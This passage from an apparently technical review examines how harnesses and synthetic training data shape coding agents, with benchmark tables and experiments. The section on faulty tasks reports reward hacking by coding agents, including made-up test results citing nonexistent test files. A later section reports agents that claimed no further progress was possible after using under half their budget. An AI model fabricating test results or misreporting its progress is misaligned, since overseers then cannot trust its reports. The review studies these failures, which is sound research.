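The weaker models gained most on SWE-bench Verified, where they had the most to learn about working as agents. But the smallest model in the table lost half its score on BaxBench, so training on tool use can damage other programming skills.

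### Problems that a model sets itself

In a self-generated curriculum, the model being trained also proposes the problems, so their difficulty can rise with its ability. *Absolute Zero* (2025) had a model write short Python programs and turn them into puzzles, for example by hiding the output and asking for it. Running the program gave the correct answer to each puzzle. The model earned a larger reward for proposing puzzles it solved less often, but nothing for puzzles it always or never solved.

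The method, which used no outside problems, raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on coding and mathematics from 40.2% to 50.4%. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version gained 13.2, so larger models improved more from training on their own puzzles.

*R-Zero* (2025) did without the Python check. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems, another answered each several times, and the most common answer counted as correct. The average mathematics score of Qwen3 4B changed over three rounds as follows:

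| Stage | Average score (%) | Gain in that round (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 5.5 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 0.4 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 0.6 |

As the problems got harder, the most common answer was wrong more often. The researchers estimated that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The model was therefore learning from more of its own mistakes, which probably explains part of the levelling off. A Python check avoids this problem but restricts the curriculum to puzzles that a short program can pose.

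### Where generated data falls short

#### Faulty and easy tasks

A faulty check can do more harm than a faulty question, because reinforcement learning trains a model to find and repeat whatever the check accepts. *Nex-N1* reports that an inspection of records found widespread reward hacking by coding agents, including made-up test results citing nonexistent test files.

DeepSeek's rule of at least one success in 100 tries removes tasks that are impossible because of an error. It doesn't remove tasks whose check wrongly accepts bad plans, because the model will pass that check easily. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes further safeguards for DeepSeek's 2026 model. One agent builds the environment and deletes traces that could give away the solution. Several others attempt the task, and an independent inspector reads their work for factual errors, mismatches between the instructions and the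 grading, and ways to cheat. The inspector is also a model, so it can miss faults that a person would notice.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) prevents some errors in machine-made tasks by building the tasks from a graph of its tools. The graph links one tool to another when the first returns a value that the second needs. Each task is a path through the graph, so it can't depend on an invented tool or on information that no tool provides.

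The evidence on easy tasks differs between imitation learning and reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found that repeated solutions to easy tasks lowered scores, so they kept at most three solutions per task. Otherwise, difficulty made no consistent difference: student models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% after training on four increasingly hard sets of tasks. These models learned by imitation, where any solved task provides a full example to copy, whether it was easy or hard. In reinforcement learning, however, a task that the model always solves provides no training signal.

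#### Too little variety

A model trained on 50,000 broken functions from a handful of projects mostly learns about those projects. Yang and colleagues fixed the number of records at 700 and found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, which ranged from 4 to 100. The wording of bug reports also matters. Claude's solutions contained 379 distinct actions when every report followed a fixed template, compared with 550 when a model wrote the reports.

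It isn't clear whether synthetic bugs are as useful as real ones. With 500 training records from SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues' model scored about 8 points higher than the published result for SWE-Gym, an earlier dataset of real bugs. But the two projects used different harnesses, which could explain some of the gap. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared training on each dataset with an identical setup and found that SWE-smith gave slightly worse results, although it is about 20 times larger.

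*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* concludes that realistic data is more valuable than a large quantity of synthetic data, though the paper also introduces its own collection of tasks from real projects. Training on these tasks raised Qwen3 30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that larger models gained more from additional training records.

Other projects look for variety outside code. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) turns ordinary text into records of tool use, without starting from a fixed list of tools. *AgentOmnia* (2026) generates tasks from graphs of dependent steps, from programs and from solvers, because each produces problems with a different structure. It runs its environments as code, which it describes as more stable than calling live services or having a language model imitate them.

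#### Work without an automatic check

A Python function can't judge whether a research report is good. *QUEST* (2026) trained research agents on fully synthetic tasks built from trees of grading criteria, and it reports that its 35-billion-parameter agent had the best overall results among recent open models. Dividing a judgment into small questions makes grading more consistent, but a person or model still has to choose the questions.

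Nex-N1's developers used a model to grade images of generated web pages and 3D scenes, but its grades were sometimes unreliable. They replaced its numerical scores with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the page was complete, and discarded code that still failed after a set number of repairs. For the semiconductor industry, *Micius-Flash* (2026) had experts review real work scenarios before a program turned them into environments. This review requires human labour that automatic generation was meant to save.

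#### Dependence on a teacher

Yang and colleagues' student model scored 40.2%, while its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 58.2% in the same harness. The student also got stuck far more often. More than 25% of its runs contained at least ten similar commands in a row, compared with under 4% for Claude. The student was trained only on successful runs, so it may have seen too few examples of recovering after getting stuck. Changes to the harness reduced the repetition but did not seem to raise the score.

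Developers can train their own teacher models instead of relying on a more advanced developer's. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of several fields, all from the same base model, then trained the final model on their outputs. The final model was slightly weaker than the specialists until further reinforcement learning closed the gap. This method depends on reliable ways to check outputs in each field, so it works least well in fields that lack them, which are also where developers most need a teacher.

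### Training inside one harness

Training records contain the conventions of the harness that produced them, such as its folder names, message formats and ways of finishing a job. *Nex-N1* tested several models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in up to three harnesses.

| Model | Terminus-2 (%) | Claude Code (%) | OpenHands (%) | Published score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 38 | 64.5 | 0 | 69.4 |
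| GLM-4.6 | 57.5 | 56 | 56 | 68 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 62 | Not tested | 53.1 | 71.3 |
| Nex-N1 | 51.2 | 62 | 63.5 | 70.6 |

MiniMax M2 scored zero in OpenHands because it kept opening a folder called "/workspace" when its instructions named "/testbed". The model could repair code, as its score in Claude Code shows. "/workspace" had probably appeared so often in its training data that the prompt couldn't override it. A harness could fix this particular failure by linking the two folders.

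*Nex-N1* describes its model as stable across harnesses, but the model's scores differ by 12.3 points between harnesses, while GLM-4.6's differ by 1.5. Practice in 200 generated harnesses didn't make it the most consistent model in the test. The gaps between the tested and published scores are a poor measure of harness dependence. Nex-N1's tested score of 63.5% is 7 points below its published 70.6%, but both came from versions of OpenHands, so the drop must have other causes, such as the smaller sample or differences between the two versions.

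DeepSeek-V3.2's score varied much less between harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, staying between 72% and 74% in DeepSeek's own harness, Claude Code and Roo Code. On Terminal-Bench 2, it scored 46.4% in Claude Code with reasoning on, but 39.3% in Terminus with reasoning off. DeepSeek couldn't use reasoning properly in Terminus because Terminus delivers tool results as user messages. The model's reasoning stays in the context only until a new user message arrives, so it would disappear after every tool call.

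With reasoning off in both harnesses, the model scored 37.1% in Claude Code, 2.2 points lower than in Terminus. So the 7-point loss in Terminus came from losing reasoning, and the rest of Terminus suited the model at least as well as Claude Code did. A developer who moves a model to a new harness should check how the harness passes on tool results before rewriting any prompts.

Unfamiliar tools were less of an obstacle. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model's reinforcement learning did not include the tools or environments used in the MCP benchmarks, yet the model scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe, compared with 35.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking and 47.9% for GPT-5. The ability to call a new tool from its description seems to transfer better than learned assumptions about where files are and how messages arrive.

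### New ability or easier access

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it acquired in pre-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues mainly for the second view. It compares the base model to a racing car's chassis and engine, and post-training to the adjustments a team makes during the season. In its example, better post-training raised the average score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48 with most of the pre-training unchanged.

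Interconnects' main evidence is that reinforcement learning needs little data. One earlier project used up to 14.3 million worked examples to teach mathematics, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can far surpass its results. Such a small set seems unlikely to contain the mathematics itself. Interconnects accepts that later training can also teach new skills, but argues that it's usually safer to assume that a skill already appeared in the model's earlier training.

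One test is to give the original model many more attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt solves it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose the original model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 200 attempts, the original model solves A almost certainly and B 98% of the time, while the trained model never solves B.

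*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks and found some tasks that the trained model could solve but the base model never did, however many attempts it had. The two results are compatible if short training mostly makes existing solutions more likely and longer training can combine them into new ones.

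Zhao and colleagues tested training on mathematics problems that the original model could solve only with the harness, and the success rate rose by 85% of its starting value. The trained model also solved about an eighth of the problems that the original had failed both with and without the harness. The original model might have solved some of these in a few hundred attempts, so they don't prove that training added an ability.

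DeepSeek's filter makes the same question hard to settle for generated tasks. It kept a general task only if the model had already solved it at least once in 100 tries, so training began with successes that were rare but possible. For a user who makes one attempt, raising the success rate from 1% to 60% is as good as a new ability. But an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities has to treat the 1% differently, because someone with enough attempts and a way to recognise success could have used the ability before training.

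## Whether the limit fades as models improve

Training can make a model do unprompted what users once had to ask for, so the elicitation gap might shrink until a plain request gets nearly the best a model can do. Some researchers expect this, while others expect the gap to last because a model will always depend on outside software for what it can read and change. They disagree partly because "harness" can mean either basic access to files and tools or elaborate procedures for using them.

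### The case for fading

The argument has three premises:

- Developers train useful prompting habits into their models.
- Models learn to do jobs that harnesses used to do, such as managing the context and building tools.
- General methods that use more computation tend to beat methods that people design by hand. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", using examples such as chess programs and speech recognition.

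#### Trained-in habits

Models have clearly learned in training some habits that prompts used to supply. Reasoning models gain little from "think step by step", and context distillation can make a model do better without a prompt than it used to do with one. But training works only for habits that suit nearly everyone, so it can't supply one company's formatting rules or one traveller's preferences.

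A model of a given size may also be limited in how much of a harness's work it can learn to do itself. A harness might have a model propose a step, check it and go back after a mistake. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model able to do each of these tasks may still be unable to represent the whole computation. A model trained to reproduce the harness's results might need more parameters or more reasoning steps. This makes it harder to replace a harness by retraining the same model, but it's less of an obstacle for newer models, which can be larger and reason for longer.

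#### Taking over the harness's work

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested whether strong models still need elaborate harnesses. The study used MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle machine-learning competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its entry does well enough against the human entries. It started with a model that could only write a program and read the error messages, then added parts to the harness in stages.

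Giving the model direct access to files and a command line brought the largest gain in the study. Once the model had that access, it hardly mattered whether the harness always tried to improve the latest attempt, always tried to improve the best one, started afresh each time, or balanced new ideas with proven ones. The largest difference between any two of these search methods was 2.7 points in percentile rank among human entrants, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

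They then removed the outside search entirely. In the resulting harness, Malena, the model picks its own experiments in a single 24-hour session. The table shows the results on 14 competitions when they added other agents to Malena, using the open-weight model GLM 5.2.

| Setup | Competitions with a medal (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 55.7 | 48.2–62.9 |
| One session that can start helper agents | 45.2 | 38.1–54.8 |
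| Three separate sessions | 52.4 | 42.8–61.9 |
| Three sessions that can message each other | 33.3 | 23.8–40.5 |

None of the additions improved performance, and messaging reduced it. The agents that could message each other also chose poorly among their own entries. They would have won medals in 53.0% of competitions if they had always submitted their best entry.

On a larger set of 30 competitions, GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% with Malena and 47.1% with the best published harness. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, the published harness MLEvolve did better than Malena on average, although the intervals overlapped. Brilliantov and colleagues conclude that training models as coding agents replaces much of what people used to build into harnesses, but that weaker models still benefit from a hand-built procedure.

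Malena is still a harness, though. When the model stops, Malena prompts it to continue, and it has tools for running background jobs and checking the time left. It was also expensive, because it sent the growing history again at every turn. A typical run with GLM 5.2 cost $12.12 in model fees, compared with $1.95 for a rival that regularly started fresh sessions. Brilliantov and colleagues may have tuned their own harness more carefully than the others, although they fixed bugs in the rival systems.

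There is less evidence that models will build all their own tools. Agents wrote useful programs for themselves while playing ARC-AGI-3, but the harness had to let them save and run those programs. Gundlach and colleagues think future models are unlikely to make advanced harnesses unnecessary by designing tools as they need them, though they have no data over time to test this. They expect harnesses to remain at least as important as they are now.

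#### General methods against hand-built ones

Brilliantov and colleagues say their result echoes Sutton's lesson. They also cite Sghaier and colleagues, who studied 35 releases of coding harnesses and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same.

Sutton's argument is a reason to doubt hand-written strategies, such as fixed stages for repairing a bug, but not every harness. He named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from more computation, and a harness that runs many attempts and tests them is a form of search. His argument also gives no reason to expect that models will stop benefiting from a program that runs their code.

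### The case for lasting

A model can't use information that it never receives. If a task needs a random four-digit code, and the code is in neither the weights nor the prompt, any model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. A better model may be quicker to look in the right file or ask the right person, but it still needs a tool for reading files or a way to ask. Access will therefore keep mattering as models improve, but a very simple harness can provide it.

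#### The control argument

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes a stronger claim by treating the harness as a control system. Let sₜ be everything the agent has stored at step t, including its context and any saved memory. The harness selects a part of this, c(sₜ), to show the model. The model uses that part to choose an action, aₜ, which produces a result, oₜ. The harness then updates what is stored:

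sₜ₊₁ = C(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The model cannot influence c or C, which are harness code. The paper concludes that recovery from errors and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness, and that no property of the model can stop relevant information from dropping out of a badly managed context.

A harness might loosen the limit by letting the model choose what to keep in its context. Suppose the action aₜ can include a note, and the harness keeps every note in the context. The code for C never changes, but what the model sees at the next step now depends on its own judgement, so a better model can manage its context better. Something like this happened on ARC-AGI-3, where newer models scored far higher even in the Standard harness, which carries forward their written notes but discards their private reasoning.

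A better model can help, but the harness still matters. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher when the harness kept its private reasoning and compacted its history. A model can't save a detail it has never seen, and it may discard one that turns out to matter fifty steps later. A person writing a fixed compaction rule can't foresee which details will matter either, so a model can do better than the rule without perfect judgement.

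The paper also argues from experience that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, noting that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code instead of removing them. But a developer might keep a part that no longer helps, or add one for convenience, safety or lower cost. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for Claude Code or Codex over METR's own general-purpose harnesses. It also reports that earlier trials, with models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, showed no major improvement.

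#### New demands from harder tasks

As models improve, they may stop needing a harness's help on familiar tasks but need it again on harder ones. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested this with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of varying strength. They ran each model in two harnesses, the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode, on 300 bug repairs, 70 tasks that required writing a whole program, and 54 that involved using existing code.

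The elaborate harness mainly helped weaker models on bug repairs, but on the more open-ended tasks it could help stronger models more, because only they could reliably use its extra features. Hu and colleagues also built their own harness by adding parts to mini-SWE-agent. On 200 program-writing tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 7.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2.

Structured tools for handling files and task-specific helper agents helped most consistently. Context compression and general-purpose helpers sometimes lowered the score. Reasoning was off for every model, and the limit on program-writing tasks was 300 steps instead of the usual 1,000. Both choices may have favoured a harness that supplied plans or saved steps.

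### Why a shrinking gap can mislead

A harness can appear to matter less as models improve, even if its effect on their odds of success stays the same, because scores on an old benchmark cannot exceed 100%. For example, a harness might always multiply a model's odds of success by 2.7. A model that solves 50% of the tasks without the harness would solve 73% with it, a gain of 23 points. A later model that solves 95% without it would solve 98% with it, a gain of only 3 points. If researchers then wrote harder tasks that the later model solved half the time without the harness, the gain would again be 23 points.

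*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had five strong models build harnesses for two weaker ones. The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.488 to 0.750 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 0.761 to 0.871. Gemini, the stronger of the two, gained less than half as many points. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.1 for GPT-5.4-mini and 2.1 for Gemini, so Gemini still benefited less, but by a smaller margin. The builders also gave Gemini less fixed code and left more of the work to the model. On tasks where Gemini already scored near the maximum, added rules sometimes made it worse.

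Very weak models can also gain little from a better harness. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) found that the benefit didn't rise or fall steadily with a model's strength. Weak models often failed to load the skills that the harness offered, or loaded them but didn't follow them. The harness effect may therefore grow for a while as models improve, and shrink only once they no longer need the help.

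Accuracy may also converge across harnesses before token use does. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared harnesses with the model held fixed and found differences of 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. For small models, accuracy can still vary widely. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a test of three lightweight coding models in six harnesses, in which one model's score differed by up to 44 points.

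### The GAIA experiment

Starace tested the prediction that the limit fades as models improve on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He registered his predictions in advance and compared three harnesses. In ReAct, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the planner-actor-rater harness, one role plans, another uses the tools and a third decides whether the answer is good enough. In the planner-executor harness, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt.

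He ran five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts per question. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. A software defect affected 314 runs, all with Claude models and mostly on Level 2 with the two planning harnesses. The table excludes those runs, except in the column that counts them as failures.

| Model | ReAct, Level 2 (%) | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 (%) | Planner-executor, Level 2 (%) | Level 2 range (points) | Level 2 range, defects as failures (points) | Level 1 range (points) |
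|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Starace made four predictions:

- **The harness would change at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more.** This was correct, since Haiku's score changed by more than 20.
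- **The strongest models would depend less on the harness.** The size of the harness effect did differ between models, but not in the predicted way. The prediction held on Level 1 with the defective runs left out. On Level 2, Opus had the largest range of all.
- **The planner-actor-rater harness would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1.** On Level 2, this held for the Claude models. Gemini and GPT-5.5 showed no clear advantage.
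- **The planner-executor harness would do especially well on questions with attached documents.** This failed. Of ten combinations of model and level, one supported the prediction and four contradicted it, and the supporting result disappeared when Starace left out the defective runs. Only 16 questions had such documents.

The 28-point range for Opus is uncertain because its best harness lost 43 of 258 runs to the defect. The range would be 14 points if all 43 would have failed and 31 if all would have succeeded. The 28-point figure leaves these runs out, which is accurate only if they would have succeeded as often as the others. But the defect involved fetching web pages, so it may have affected difficult searches more often.

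The tools differed as well. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with ReAct therefore mix the effects of tools and procedure. Comparing the two planning harnesses, which had identical tools, gives quite different results. Their Level 2 scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. This pattern among the Claude models fits the prediction that the limit fades as models improve, although it comes mostly from Haiku's very poor results in the planner-executor harness. Gemini's scores still differed by 11 points.

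Starace had planned to run the models with reasoning on but turned it off because of the cost. A separate planning step might help less when a model already plans in its private reasoning. Starace rightly concludes that the experiment gives no assurance that stronger models depend less on their harness, but it is only weak evidence that they depend on it more.

### Agents that stop too early

Some recent agents have done much better after small changes to their instructions. In experiments from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model write poems a hidden judge would like. The agent could submit batches of poems for scoring, up to a fixed number of scores. It had to work out the judge's preferences and decide when its prompt was good enough.

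The researchers added a prompt in which they told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible, and gave general advice on testing ideas. They also introduced handoffs, in which the harness ended the session whenever the agent submitted a final answer and started a new agent with the saved files and a summary. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested.

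The new prompt led agents to analyse each score more carefully, though they didn't request more scores. Frequent fresh starts kept them working for longer. Simply demanding more effort worked badly. When the harness prompted agents to keep improving after each submission, agents in 13 of 15 runs eventually claimed that nothing more could help, having used less than half of their budget on average. When agents had to use 95% of the budget before finishing, they wasted it by scoring huge batches from prompts they had already tried.

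These results suggest that models from early 2026 still gave up too soon on open-ended work. The effect wasn't specific to Claude, since telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable raised its score from 0.133 to 0.412 with a budget of 1,000 scores. But the researchers knew that a high score was possible, so their prompt partly gave the model the kind of information that someone with a new research problem usually doesn't have. The experiments also covered only one kind of task, with five hidden judges.

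### Waiting for a better model

One argument against harness work is that waiting about six months for a better model brings a larger gain. The strongest version is that on tasks like those in SWE-bench, even the best harness of three years from now might improve a current model less than six months of model progress would. The main evidence is METR's early work on agents, in which OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 helped far more than METR's changes to prompts and tools. The argument is compatible with large gains from extra training of existing models, which is how reasoning models were developed.

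Progress on ARC-AGI-3 partly supports it. About six months of new models added more points than a better harness then added to the newest model's score. In the poem experiments, nobody measured how much waiting six months for newer models would have added, but a short prompt and a simple restart procedure doubled the score.

Most developers can build a harness now and still switch to a better model later. Suppose a harness takes one month to build and adds 10 points, and a new model arrives after six months. Even if the new model makes the harness useless, its users have had five months of better results. If the harness takes five months to build, waiting makes more sense. The argument is stronger for a safety evaluator who worries that someone will later build a much better harness for today's model. If the argument is right, newer models will be the greater concern by then.

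### What each side predicts

Both sides expect a model to do worse without search, files or a record of its earlier work, so experiments that take these away can't settle the dispute. The table lists which results from the next generation of models could settle it.

| Test | If the limit fades | If the limit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Add planning, search procedures and helpers to a plain session with the same tools | No gain, even on new and harder tasks | Gains return on harder tasks |
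| Let the model choose what stays in its context | It does at least as well as with hand-written rules | Hand-written rules stay ahead on long jobs |
| Tell the model that a high score is possible | Little effect, because it already persists | Scores on open-ended tasks still rise a lot |
| Use a harness built for the previous model | It adds nothing or gets in the way | It still helps, or a redesigned one does |

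A fair test would run successive models from one developer in the same set of harnesses, with identical tools and budgets. It would include new tasks that the latest model solves about half the time, so that scores near the maximum don't hide differences between harnesses. Researchers would also need time to design a harness for the latest model, since one tuned to its predecessor might improve its performance less than a new one could.

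Such a test needs many more runs than most studies have had. Researchers have to compare the difference between harnesses on the old model with the difference on the new one. With success rates near 50% and n independent runs for each of the four combinations of model and harness, the standard error of that comparison is 1/√n. Detecting a drop in the harness effect from 10 points to 5 at two standard errors would take about 1,600 runs per combination. Starace planned 258 per combination on Level 2, which gives a standard error of at least 6 points.
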